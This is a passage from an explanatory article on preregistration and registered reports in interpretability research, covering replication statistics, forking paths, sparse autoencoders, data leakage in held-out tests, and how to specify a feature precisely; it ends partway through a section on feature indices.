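# Preregistration and registered reports for interpretability research

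## What preregistration is and why interpretability findings need it

Preregistration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before anyone has seen the results. A registered report is a publication format in which reviewers judge this plan and the journal agrees to publish the study, all before the results exist. Medicine adopted registration first, and psychology took it up widely in the 2010s. More recently, a few researchers have begun to use it in interpretability, the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies the internals of trained neural networks to find out how they produce their outputs.

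Interpretability researchers mostly work by searching a network and finding patterns that nobody predicted. Such a pattern may be real or an accident of the data in which it was found, and researchers cannot tell which from the search alone. Preregistration lets them test the pattern as a claim that could prove false. They write down the claim and fix the test in advance, then run the test on data they did not use in the search.

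### What each format adds to ordinary publication

In ordinary publication, reviewers see a study only after the team has run it, analysed it and written it up. They see the analysis the team chose to report. If the team tried four others first, the paper doesn't have to mention them.

A preregistration lets readers compare a paper with its authors' original plan. The authors enter the plan on a site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which dates the entry. The plan does not have to cover everything, and the authors may depart from it if they say where and why. Readers can then distinguish confirmatory results, for which the authors fixed the hypothesis, data and analysis beforehand, from exploratory ones, for which they made choices after seeing the data.

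The textbook chapter *Preregistration* describes a case where preregistration would have helped. In 2015 Berkowitz and colleagues reported a year-long trial of a free app for children, which randomly assigned participants to maths or reading. Their main result was that children in families that frequently used the maths app made larger gains in maths. The paper's central figure did not show the plain comparison between the two groups. Another researcher, Frank, used the open data to make that comparison in 2016 and found no significant difference. Nobody outside the team can know whether it had always planned to split the families by how much they used the app, or did so only after running the plain comparison and disliking the result. A dated plan would have shown whether the split was planned in advance.

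Preregistration alone does not prevent publication bias, the preference of journals for positive results. A team can follow its plan exactly, find no effect, and then fail to get the paper published. Registered reports address this problem because the journal commits to the paper before the result is known. Reviewers assess the study both before and after it is run, and the first review lets them point out design flaws while there is still time to fix them.

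### Forking paths

Studies in psychology and ecology usually report a p-value, the probability of seeing data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect. By convention, a p-value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant. This threshold limits false positives to one in twenty when there is no effect, but only if the researcher would have run the same test whatever the data looked like.

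Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices in design and analysis that can change a result, such as whether to stop after 20, 200 or 2,000 participants. Five decisions with five reasonable options each give 5⁵, or 3,125, ways to analyse one dataset. Statisticians have corrections for running many tests, but a correction has to count every analysis the researcher might have run, and people lose track of those they considered only briefly.

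P-hacking means trying different options for such choices until the p-value falls below the threshold. For example, a team tests 40 people, gets a p-value of 0.08, recruits ten more and tests again. Hypothesizing after the results are known, or HARKing, means presenting a hypothesis drawn from the data as though it had been made beforehand. For example, a team looks for an effect of rainfall on nesting, finds an effect of temperature instead, and writes an introduction that predicts the temperature effect. Scholars still disagree about how much harm HARKing does. There is more agreement that hiding it is harmful, since readers who believe that a prediction came before the results will give it too much credit.

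All of this can happen in good faith. A researcher who tries a different way of handling outliers because the first "looked wrong" may be right about the outliers. But researchers recheck results that look wrong more often than results that look right.

### The replication crisis and its parallel in ecology

Researchers could mostly only guess how much such habits had damaged published science until they began repeating studies in bulk. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported 100 replications of studies from three psychology journals. Each team chose one key effect before collecting any data, showed its protocol to the original researchers and registered it publicly. Of the 100 original studies, 97 had reported significant results, but only 35 of those 97 (36%) had significant results when repeated. The average effect, as a correlation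 coefficient, fell from 0.403 to 0.197. The replications had an average power of 0.92, so roughly nine in ten should have been significant if the original effects were real and as large as reported.

*Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), a larger and later study, found a somewhat higher replication rate. It covered 274 claims from 164 papers in 54 journals, and 49.3% of the papers replicated by the usual test of a statistically significant result in the original direction. The median correlation dropped from 0.25 to 0.10. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen definitions of a successful replication, so no single percentage is conclusive. A failed replication is also not proof of p-hacking. The project selected only positive results, and some of those would have shrunk on a second measurement even if the original work was done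 honestly. Small samples and publication bias also contribute to failed replications.

Ecology has had few large replication projects, partly because it is hard to repeat a study of a rare species or a remote forest. Evidence about the reliability of its findings is therefore indirect, starting with what researchers admit to. *Questionable research practices in ecology and evolution* (Fraser, Parker and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 807 ecologists and evolutionary biologists. At least once in their careers, 64% said they had left out results because they were not significant, 42% had collected more data after checking for significance, and 51% had reported an unexpected finding as if they had predicted it. The last figure is well above the 27% in an earlier survey of American psychologists. Only 15% of the people contacted replied, and very few respondents said they did any of these things often.

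Yang, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues (2023), in *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power, and magnitude (Type M)*, reanalysed 87 meta-analyses, which are studies that pool the results of many earlier ones. After correcting for publication bias, they estimated that primary studies had an average power of 15% and typically exaggerated effects about fourfold. Low power leads to exaggeration because, when a study is too small to detect the true effect reliably, the estimates that reach significance are mostly those that chance has inflated, and those are the ones that get published. After the correction, 33 of the 50 pooled averages that had been significant no longer were. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is a statistical model that can overshoot or undershoot. Their paper is also a registered report, and it lists three departures from its plan.

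Kimmel, Avolio and Ferraro (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Empirical evidence of widespread exaggeration bias and selective reporting in ecology*, which covered more than 350 studies from five prominent journals. Žanko and Culina reanalysed their data in *The significance gap* and found that 98.9% of the studies contained at least one significant result, although only 49.7% of the individual estimates were significant. The 98.9% does not by itself show that studies were selected for having significant results, because the median study reported 30 estimates. If each estimate had an independent 49.7% chance of significance, a study with *n* estimates would contain at least one significant result with probability 1 − (1 − 0.497)ⁿ, which averages 99.0% over the studies. The pressure to publish may well be one reason why papers report so many estimates, though. A study with 30 estimates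 will nearly always have a significant result to report, and interpretability studies can produce far more than 30.

### Looking inside a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, from the list before it. A large language model, which predicts text piece by piece, has a separate list, often several thousand numbers long, for every piece of text at every layer. One can picture each list as a point in a space with one dimension per number.

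A feature is a pattern of activity, often a direction in that space, that researchers take to stand for something: the text is in French, say, or a quotation has opened and not yet closed. Single numbers in the list seldom correspond to anything so tidy, because one number tends to respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that they train to rewrite each list of activations *x* as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

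x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here each *d* is a direction, each *f* is how strongly that direction is active on the given input, and *b* is a fixed offset. In the basic version, training penalises both the error of the approximation and the sum of the *f*s, and the second penalty pushes nearly all the *f*s to zero on any one input. The dictionary usually has many more entries than the list has numbers. The directions are given meanings only after training, when a person or another language model reads the inputs on which each direction is most active and writes a label.

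With a probe, the researcher starts from the meaning. She picks a property, such as whether a film review is favourable, and trains a small classifier to read it off the activations. If the classifier works, the information is present. The network may still make no use of it. Probes, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, detect what a network encodes and not what it uses, and to report the first as evidence of the second is to measure one thing and claim another. (The title recalls a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotion in a dead fish.)

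Researchers test what a network uses by changing an activation and watching the output. They may ablate a component, in the simplest case by setting it to zero, or patch it by copying in the value it took on another input. These interventions give better evidence than probes, but they can still mislead. Ablating a component that matters sometimes changes nothing, because another part of the network compensates. Patching can produce an effect for the wrong reason. *Position* (2026), an essay on causal claims in the field, cites a 2023 study in which Wang and colleagues used patching to identify a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, in this case working out which of two people in a sentence receives something. A year later, Makelov and colleagues showed that one form of patching can create an illusion, in which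 the direction the researcher changes is not the one the behaviour depends on.

### Claims about the network and claims about the world

Suppose researchers train a network to predict from recordings of birdsong how many chicks each singer will raise, and a sparse autoencoder finds a feature that is active on a short buzzing note. The researchers might claim that this feature responds to the note and raises the predicted number of chicks. That is a claim about the network, which they can test with more recordings and with interventions. If they also claim that males that sing the note raise more chicks, they are making a claim about the world, which an ornithologist could test by listening to males and counting the chicks in their nests, without examining the network.

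Either claim can be true without the other. Most of the recordings with the note may have come from a single wood that happened to be full of caterpillars. In that case, the network does rely on the note, but the claim about the birds will fail in other woods. Or males with the buzzing note may indeed raise more chicks, but the label is wrong because the feature responds to any sound at that pitch.

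The distinction matters most to people who hope to extract knowledge from models. A network trained on more recordings than anyone could listen to may well have picked up regularities that no ornithologist has noticed. But a claim about the network, however well established, describes only what the network absorbed from its training data, including quirks of the microphones. Researchers could understand the network perfectly and find that it was wrong about birds. They learn something new about birds only when a claim about birds passes its own test. The feature is a source of hypotheses, and testing them is ordinary field science, where the experience of psychologists and ecologists applies almost unchanged.

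### Why interpretability is exposed

Claims about the network also need protection, perhaps more than claims in psychology did. One reason is that a single sparse autoencoder can return tens of thousands of features, and if a researcher compares enough of them with any property, some will match by chance. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, calls on statisticians to develop multiple-testing methods for researchers who screen thousands of neurons, and notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether an interpretation is complete or will generalise. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that when several incompatible explanations fit the same data, the chance of choosing a spurious one grows with the number and complexity of the explanations available. Some standard methods return plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

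Each candidate feature also comes with forking paths, because an interpretability researcher chooses a layer, a dictionary size, a cut-off for counting a feature as active, a set of prompts and a measure of success. Five options for each choice would again make 3,125 analyses per feature, or about 31 million for a dictionary of ten thousand features. Most of these analyses would give nearly the same answer as similar ones, so they amount to far fewer than 31 million independent chances to be fooled, but still many more than any paper mentions.

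Labels make the problem worse because researchers can keep broadening them to fit new evidence. A researcher who calls a feature "legal disputes" and then finds it active on a passage about a family quarrel can rename it "formal disagreement", and later just "conflict", and at each step the label fits everything seen so far. This is a small-scale form of HARKing, and it can happen without anyone noticing. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a study of small language models, says the literature is full of statements such as "this head is an induction head" (a head is a component that moves information between positions in a text), which don't let a sceptical reader tell a real mechanism from a story fitted to noise. The study therefore set numerical thresholds before the analysis, so that a claim that missed its threshold counted as a failure and could not be quietly replaced with a weaker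 one. It reports that three of the project's most useful results came from such failures.

Interpretability researchers can also rerun an analysis quickly, often within an hour, and the discarded runs leave no trace in the paper. An extra experiment in psychology takes weeks and participants' fees, and in ecology it can take another breeding season. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) addresses the problem of unreported runs in a related kind of research, where scientists experiment on AI systems in place of human subjects. Its template includes questions about how many versions of a prompt the researchers tried, which models they tested during development, and whether early results shaped the final hypotheses. These questions would need little rewording for someone who trains sparse autoencoders.

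Until recently hardly anyone in the field was asking them. In *Preregistering NLP research*, van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021) searched the main archive of language technology papers for any mention of preregistration and found four. By 2026, some interpretability studies were preregistering their predictions. *Natural Ungrokking* (2026), for example, committed every confirmatory prediction and threshold to version control, software that keeps a history of changes to files, before the relevant data existed or before anyone had read them. The researchers released the registration document with their code, so readers can check whether the predictions came first.

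Van Miltenburg and colleagues also discussed an objection that most interpretability researchers would recognise. The statisticians Gelman and Loken wrote that they could never have formulated their most important hypotheses ahead of time, because they had learned so much by looking at the data. Researchers can address this by looking at the data first and then registering a second study on new data, as Gelman and Loken themselves suggest where feasible. An ecologist may have to wait until spring for new data, but an interpretability researcher can usually run the network on text it has not yet processed. Because this takes little effort, it is easy to search too much, but also easy to check the findings.

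## Separating exploration from the test

If a researcher searches ten thousand features of the birdsong network for the one that best matches the number of chicks each male raised, the feature she picks will match well in those recordings even if the note it responds to has nothing to do with chicks. She needs to test the match on recordings she didn't use to choose the feature.

A researcher can keep some recordings for testing by setting them aside before she begins. She can explore the rest freely, trying any layer, dictionary or label as often as she likes. When she has a claim worth testing, she freezes it by writing down the feature, its label, the predicted effect and the analysis, and by saving the exact versions of the network, the autoencoder and the code. She opens the held-out recordings only after this, then runs the frozen analysis once and reports the result, whatever it is.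 If the claim fails, she can add the opened recordings to her exploration data and return to exploring, but she will need a fresh held-out set to test her next claim.

She should keep all recordings of one male on the same side of the split, or better still all recordings from one wood. If she divides the recordings at random, a male who sang in twenty of them will almost certainly appear on both sides, and a quirk of his voice that happens to go with a large brood will seem to replicate. With text, the same rule applies to documents by one author and to copies of one article.

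### Two portions, three portions or new data

The simplest design splits the data into two portions, one for exploration and one for the test. This makes the test less precise, because an estimate from half the data has a standard error about 1.4 times as large as one from all of it. The researcher therefore needs twice as many recordings to test the claim as precisely as she could without the split. Weak patterns are also harder to spot when she explores only half the data.

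Some researchers add a third portion of data between exploration and the final test, and use it to screen their hypotheses. Fewer hypotheses then reach the final test, so the correction for multiple testing can be milder. Screening also exposes bugs in the analysis code while there is still time to fix them. But if exploration takes half the data and the other two portions a quarter each, the final standard error is twice what the full data would give. Screening will also discard some true hypotheses by chance.

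A researcher who collects new data for the test can explore all the data she already has. New data also make the test harder, because a held-out portion shares the quirks of its source. If every recording came from the wood full of caterpillars, the claim about the buzzing note can pass on the held-out recordings but fail on recordings from the next valley. The review *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* describes a network that Korot and colleagues trained to tell a person's sex from photographs of the retina. Its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6% on images from outside its original dataset.

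Researchers can also choose new data to separate rival explanations. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) trained a similar network and asked whether it relied on a pattern of light receptors that might arise in women because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes. They tested the network on photographs from 36 people with Turner syndrome, who have a single X chromosome and so could not have the pattern. It classified 33 of the 36 as female, so the team rejected the hypothesis. A random split of the original photographs could not have settled the question, because nearly all the women in them would have had two X chromosomes.

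The choice of design depends partly on the kind of claim. New activations are easy to generate, but testing a claim about the world requires someone to collect real-world outcomes. Splitting the data into exploration and test sets is therefore most useful when outcomes are hard to collect.

### How held-out data leak into the claim

A leak is any way that held-out examples can influence a claim before researchers test it. Interpretability has more possible leaks than psychology because researchers train or tune several things between the raw data and the claim.

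The earliest leak occurs when researchers train the sparse autoencoder on all the data, including the held-out portion. The autoencoder can then use a direction to represent some peculiarity of the held-out recordings, such as a tractor that passed on two mornings, which inflates any measure of how well its features describe those recordings. It cannot learn a chance link between a note and the number of chicks, because it gets no information about broods. Researchers can avoid the leak by training the autoencoder on the exploration portion alone, or by using one that others trained elsewhere. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) treats training on an outside corpus as the step that generates the hypotheses. Every entry in the dictionary is then a candidate that predates the study, although a researcher who tests them all has to correct for thousands of tests.

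Information from held-out documents can also leak into feature labels. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers typically score a label by having a language model, given only the label, predict where the feature is active in other texts, then correlating the predictions with the actual activity. If the label was based on documents that include held-out ones, it will partly describe those documents, and its score on them will be too high. The same happens if researchers generate several labels and keep the one that scores best on the held-out documents.

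Choosing the layer with the best accuracy on the held-out data inflates the reported accuracy. If none of a network's 30 layers carries any information about a property that half of 600 held-out passages have, a probe at each layer would be right about 50% of the time, give or take two percentage points. The best of the 30 would reach about 54% by luck if the layers' errors were independent. Errors in neighbouring layers tend to be similar, so the real inflation is probably smaller, but a reader who sees "54% at layer 17" cannot tell by how much.

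The cut-off above which a feature counts as active causes the same problem if researchers adjust it until the held-out examples separate well. Even a neutral-looking rule such as "the top 5% of activations" leaks a little information from the held-out data if they calculate the 5% over all the data. They should calculate the cut-off on the exploration data alone and apply it unchanged to the held-out data.

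Even if the researcher has never seen the held-out text, the network's developers may have trained it on that text. A network can memorise passages, so its activity on them may differ from its activity on unfamiliar ones, and a feature that seems to predict an outcome may partly reflect a memory of that outcome. This undermines claims about how the network handles new text. It matters much less for a claim about birds if people listen for the note and count the chicks without the network's help. Researchers who train their own network can set the held-out portion aside before training. Those who study a large language model seldom know exactly what its developers trained it on, so text written after its release is the safest choice.

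Repeated looks at the held-out data are harder to notice, because each one seems harmless. Suppose a researcher has 400 worthless rules for guessing whether a passage is sarcastic, and 1,000 held-out passages, half of them sarcastic. She checks each rule once on those passages and reverses it if it scores below 50%. The rules now score about 51.3% on average, barely above chance. But a majority vote of all 400 will be right on about 69% of the held-out passages, and on 50% of any others.

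### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), Dwork and colleagues describe an algorithm, Thresholdout, that lets researchers question a held-out set many times and limits the damage. The researcher has full access to a training set, while a program controls access to the held-out set. Her questions have to take the form of an average, such as the share of passages on which a rule is right. For each question φ the program compares the two sets:

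difference = | average of φ on the held-out set − average of φ on the training set |

The program compares the difference between the training and held-out averages with a threshold, to which it adds some random noise. If the difference is below the threshold, the researcher gets the training average, which she could have calculated herself. If it is above, she gets the held-out average with noise added, and the program deducts one from a budget. Once the budget reaches zero, the program returns no more answers.

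In the sarcasm example, suppose the training set also contains 1,000 passages and the threshold is eight percentage points. A worthless rule's score will hardly ever differ by that much between the two sets, so the researcher gets back 400 training averages and learns almost nothing about whether each rule scores above or below 50% on the held-out passages. She therefore uses the training averages to decide which rules to reverse. When she submits the majority vote, it scores 69% on the training set and about 50% on the held-out set. The gap exceeds the threshold, so the program returns a figure near 50% and counts one answer against her limit.

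The noise provides differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee first developed to protect people's records in databases. Replacing any single held-out passage would barely change the probability of any answer, so the answers cannot reveal much about the peculiarities of that set. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), a companion paper, mentions a related algorithm by Blum and Hardt that keeps the leaderboard of a machine learning competition accurate even when competitors submit entries repeatedly.

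Thresholdout has limits for interpretability work. It misses overfitting smaller than its threshold, and the noise it adds makes its answers less precise. Its guarantee covers requests for averages, so it does not apply when a researcher reads held-out passages to see what a feature responds to. She also usually has the held-out text on her own disk and could open it at any time, so someone else would have to run the algorithm. For a single frozen claim, it is simpler to check the held-out data once. Thresholdout makes more sense when many researchers share a large held-out set.

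### A network that suggested differences between eyes

*Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023) used a three-way division to investigate how male and female retinas differ in photographs. Ophthalmologists cannot tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, but neural networks can.

They trained a network using a development set of 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes, and kept all images of each patient in the same partition. On unseen images from a Vancouver hospital, the network gave a randomly chosen male eye a higher "male" score than a randomly chosen female one about 73% of the time. On images from a public dataset, the figure was 66%. A control network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

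To find hypotheses, the team next mapped the image regions that most affected the network's decision, and used another technique to alter photographs until the network rated them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels, and the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, became sharper. The team drew two themes from these pictures, more prominent vessels and a more prominent disc in men, and turned them into 14 directional hypotheses about measurable quantities. They admit that this stage was subjective, and they had picked the settings of the second technique that gave the most interpretable pictures. That would be a serious problem if the pictures were the evidence, but they only supplied hypotheses to test on other images.

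The team tested all 14 on 100 new images and reported that nine showed a significant difference in the predicted direction. They tested nine again on a further 400 images, with a correction for multiple testing, and five passed. The effects below are absolute differences between the sexes, measured in standard deviations.

| Measurement | Effect in 100 images | Effect in 400 images | Corrected p-value in 400 images |
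|---|---|---|---|
| Number of vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.014 |
| Number of vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 0.016 |
| Brightness around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.023 |
| Total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.045 |
| Vessel coverage, upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.048 |
| Area of the optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | 0.177 |
| Vessel coverage, lower outer quarter | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.404 |
| Radius of the vessel-free centre | 0.55 | 0.02 | 0.416 |
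| Vessel coverage, whole image | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.416 |

All nine effects shrank, eight of them by more than two thirds. The team had deliberately kept the first set small so that only the largest effects would stand out. With 100 images, a difference has to reach about a third of a standard deviation to be significant. A true difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would reach that threshold only about one time in three, when chance inflated the measured difference. The screening stage therefore probably missed some real differences and certainly exaggerated those it kept. The last 400 images alone give a better estimate of how large the differences are.

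The paper reports that nine of the 14 hypotheses passed the first stage, but its table shows ten with a p-value below 0.05. The text lists vessel coverage of the macula, the central part of the retina, among the nine, but the second test leaves it out and includes coverage of the whole image. If the team had tested the macula as a tenth hypothesis and found nothing, the correction would have raised every p-value in the last column by a ninth, and total vessel length and coverage of the upper outer quarter would have ended just above 0.05. The same two would have failed with two-sided tests, which count a difference in either direction. The published figures match one-sided tests, which are reasonable for hypotheses with a direction, but readers have to take that choice on trust. A dated plan would have shown which hypotheses the team meant to carry into the second test and whether it had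 chosen one-sided tests in advance.

The vessel nodes, the vessel branches and the darker area around the disc in men would have survived either change. However, nodes and branches are nearly the same measurement. The 500 test images also came from the same Vancouver hospital as part of the training data, so photographs taken elsewhere would be a stronger test. The team also taught 26 ophthalmologists what to look for, and their accuracy at picking the male eye from a pair rose from 52% to 66%. A group of 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs improved just as much. Both groups had practised on 50 pairs with feedback, so they may have learned cues that nobody had described to them.

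Even so, verifying five of 14 guessed differences gives a better-founded result than the earlier literature did. Delavari and colleagues point out that a previous study by Yamashita and colleagues tested about 40 measurements on one dataset without correcting for the number of tests. Delavari and colleagues' own later paper, *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025), stops at the exploratory stage. They trained networks on images of eyes damaged by diabetes and found that the maps highlighted the macula in women and the optic disc and outer vessels in men. They suggest that women may be at greater risk of swelling in the macula, and say that others need to test this. Those tests will have to use different images, because the idea came from the 448 images in their test set.

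### Hypotheses from sparse autoencoder features

Delavari's team drew up their 14 hypotheses by eye. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) automated this step for text. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts from texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their clicks. It uses an existing language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, then trains a sparse autoencoder on the lists. A regression with a penalty on the number of features selects the autoencoder features that best predict the outcome. Finally, a language model compares texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is weakly active and describes the difference. One feature described this way in headlines, "mentions being surprised or shocked", was associated with more clicks.

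Movva and colleagues tested the method on headlines, restaurant reviews and speeches in the US Congress. They learned the hypotheses from the training and validation portions and kept the remaining 4,400 headline pairs, 10,000 reviews and 12,000 speeches for the test. In the test, a language model, not the autoencoder, read each text and noted whether the concept in the hypothesis was present. The team then checked whether the concept predicted the outcome. The hypothesis is therefore a claim about the texts, and it could be true even if the feature behind it did not represent one clear concept.

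Of 60 hypotheses, 20 for each dataset, 45 were significant at a threshold of 0.0025, which corrects for the 20 tests on each dataset. If all 60 had been false, fewer than one would have passed on average. Three competing methods each produced between 20 and 24 significant hypotheses. The 15 failures do not all show that a hypothesis is false, because the team tested the hypotheses together in one regression, where a true hypothesis can fail if another overlaps with it. The significant hypotheses were also modest predictors. On the headlines, no single hypothesis was much better than chance at predicting which of two would get more clicks.

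The paper includes a mathematical result that shows why the label needs its own test. Define the separation *S* of a concept or feature as the difference in average outcome between texts that have it and texts that don't, with outcomes between 0 and 1. Then

S(label) ≥ S(feature) − (1 − m) / q

Here *m* is the lower of two rates: how often the feature is active when the concept is present, and how often the concept is present when the feature is active. *q* is the share of texts without the concept or the share without the feature, whichever is smaller. Suppose a feature has a separation of 0.20, both rates are 85%, and the concept and the feature are each absent from 95% of texts. The formula subtracts 0.15/0.95, or about 0.16, so it guarantees the label a separation of only 0.04. A label can therefore sound right and fit its feature fairly well, yet lose most of the feature's separation.

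The held-out test leaves two problems unsolved. The first is that the language model that annotated the speeches may have been trained on some of them, since they date from 2005 to 2007. If it recognises a speech as a Democrat's, it may be more likely to label the speech as criticising tax breaks for the wealthy. The second is confounding, which no random split can remove. If reviews of cheap restaurants mention parking more often and also give lower ratings, parking will predict low ratings on both sides of the split. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses confounding by changing the selection step to pick features that predict the outcome after controlling for variables the researcher names, such as price, but the researcher still has to think of those variables.

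### Is the distinction clear enough to use?

Some methodologists doubt that research divides into exploratory and confirmatory work. Rubin (2020), in *Does Preregistration Improve the Credibility of Research Findings?*, reviews 17 supposed benefits of preregistration. He concludes that it does not help readers judge findings when researchers explain their reasoning, publish their data and code, and show that their conclusions hold under other sensible analyses. He also calls the exploratory–confirmatory distinction problematic, citing Devezer and colleagues. He argues that if "confirmatory" simply means preregistered, then the claim that confirmatory results are more credible is circular.

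The alternative is to call a test confirmatory if the hypothesis came before the result, but then it is unclear whose knowledge counts. Rubin imagines a researcher who sees a result and then finds a published hypothesis that fits it, such as a 2016 paper's hypothesis that men tend to have higher self-esteem than women. She had not seen the hypothesis before, although others in the field already knew it. Rubin thinks the order in which she learned things is irrelevant. He cares whether the hypothesis follows from earlier theory and evidence or whether somebody derived it from the result now offered as support.

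This criterion is a good one, and it supports splitting the data. Researchers learn from the activations, not from theory, that entry 4,012 of a dictionary responds to legal disputes, so on Rubin's own account they need other activations to support that label. The circularity also disappears if the definition refers to the data instead of registration. Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields*, found that definitions of confirmatory research from many disciplines share a few elements, all of which a reader can check. The hypothesis is specific and comes first, the data differ from those that suggested it, and the researchers deliberately limit their freedom in design and analysis.

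Rubin proposes open data and code as a substitute for registration, but this works less well for interpretability than for his own example. In that example, a study of whether jelly beans cause acne tests 20 colours and reports only the green ones. Anyone who opens the dataset will find the other 19 colours. An interpretability dataset contains the text and the final autoencoder, but not the layers and dictionary sizes that the team tried and dropped. His case of the borrowed hypothesis has a similar weakness, because the literature on self-esteem contains hundreds of hypotheses, and a researcher who looks through them after seeing her data will find one that fits.

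Part of the objection still holds, because "exploratory" and "confirmatory" are poor labels for whole studies. Lange and colleagues accept this, describing a continuum between the two and noting that one study can contain both. They also argue that most published comparisons of statistical methods are exploratory, although some are taken to be confirmatory. It is more informative to state, for each claim, which data were used to develop it and which were used to test it. Rubin is also right that a registration date does not show that a study is good, since a team can register a bad hypothesis and a bad test of it.

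Another worry is that registration gets in the way of people who build models. At a psychology conference in 2018, Richard Shiffrin argued that science is post hoc and that most progress comes from unexpected results. Trish Van Zandt tweeted that preregistering models would serve no useful purpose, and Danielle Navarro preferred an iterative process with each step recorded in a notebook. Much interpretability research is similarly iterative. A team working out how a network does addition will revise its account many times and could not have written the final version in advance.

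The psychologist Eric-Jan Wagenmakers replied in a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, *Don't Interfere with my Art*. He agrees that people who are purely exploring have no urgent need to register anything. They can try whatever they like if they stop interpreting their p-values, which lose their meaning once the number of attempts is unknown. He thinks modellers seldom accept this condition, because they grow fond of their models and want to conclude more than "this is an interesting model for the present sample". He would let them build a model freely, then register its test on new data. Navarro's notebook is also worth keeping because it records what a team tried, but the data that shaped a model still can't be used to test it.

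Wagenmakers also describes a compromise for analysts who must see the data before choosing a model. In a 2017 study with Dutilh and others, he registered the modeller's task and then gave the modeller a dataset with the key outcome shuffled. The modeller could choose a suitable model but could not steer it towards a preferred result. An interpretability team could do the same by having a colleague shuffle the chick counts among the held-out recordings. The researcher could then check that her code runs and that the feature is active often enough to analyse, and fix her plan before the colleague restores the real counts. This protects a claim about how the feature relates to chick counts, but not a claim about which recordings activate the feature, because she would see those activations while she could still change the plan.

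## Specifying the feature and the predicted effect

Before a researcher opens her held-out data, she has to write down her claim precisely enough that someone else could find the same feature, run the same test and reach the same verdict. "Feature 1553 detects zinc-binding sites" is too vague because it doesn't identify the autoencoder the feature belongs to or specify how accurately the feature must detect these sites for the claim to count as true.

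### What identifies a feature

Feature 1553 is a real example. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it in Boltz-1, a network that predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its chain of amino acids. Biologists call each amino acid in the chain a residue, and Boltz-1 computes a list of activations for every residue, much as a language model does for every piece of text. Anyone who wanted to measure the feature again would need these details:

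| Field | Entry for feature 1553 |
|---|---|
| Network | Boltz-1, with the exact version of its weights |
| Layer | 20 of the 48 in the network's trunk, on the pass labelled "recycle 1" |
| Position | Every residue in the chain |
| Autoencoder | 2,048 features, 256 active at a time, random seed 1, from a public release |
| Index | 1553 |
| Threshold for "active" | 0.6 of the feature's maximum |
| Label | Zinc coordination, by the amino acids histidine and cysteine |
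| Examples behind the label | Windows of 33 residues around the feature's peaks, with protein names and nearby database annotations |

A layer number alone is ambiguous because researchers can read activations at several points in a layer. The preregistration in *HiPACE* (2026), a study of sparse autoencoders, names the network (Pythia-160m, a small open language model), a public autoencoder with 32,768 features, and the residual stream after layer 6, which is the running total to which each layer adds its output. A later amendment added tests on the output of one component within a layer. An autoencoder trained on either of these sets of activations does not work on the other. The first amendment had replaced the original network, Gemma-2-2B, because users must accept its licence manually. It helps to choose a network that others can easily download.

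The threshold can change what a feature appears to represent. Jedryszek and Crook's feature 484 is labeled as relating to runs of glutamine, an amino acid. At 0.6 of its maximum, the feature is active on less than 1% of all glutamines, and 65% of the residues on which it is active are glutamine. At 0.15 of its maximum, it is active on half of all glutamines, but only 8% of its activity falls on them. The researcher should also record the threshold as an absolute activation value, because the maximum depends on which proteins she ran, and state how the autoencoder scales its directions. Doubling a direction's length and halving its activation leaves their product unchanged, so "active above 3.0" can't be interpreted without the scale.

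The entry should include the examples used to write the label, because the label was written to fit them. Jedryszek and Crook had a language model write their labels. Because they had kept a list of the examples, they could score each label again without the proteins the model had seen, and no verdict changed. When they removed every protein that had supplied any of a feature's windows, including windows the model had not seen, two features had too few active residues left to test and a third fell below the threshold.

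Examples of a feature's activity also don't show when the feature is inactive. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature was active, asked it for ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on those too. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on a standard test of interpretability, 82 were active on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poor new passages do not explain these results. Human readers, who did not know where each passage came from, rated 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for other real examples. A label therefore needs two predictions: how often the concept is present when the feature is active, and how often the feature is active when the concept is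 present.

### Why an index alone fails

An index is only a position in a file, so shuffling an autoencoder's features changes their indices but not the features themselves. If a researcher trains another autoencoder on the same layer and looks for her feature by its direction, she often won't find it.

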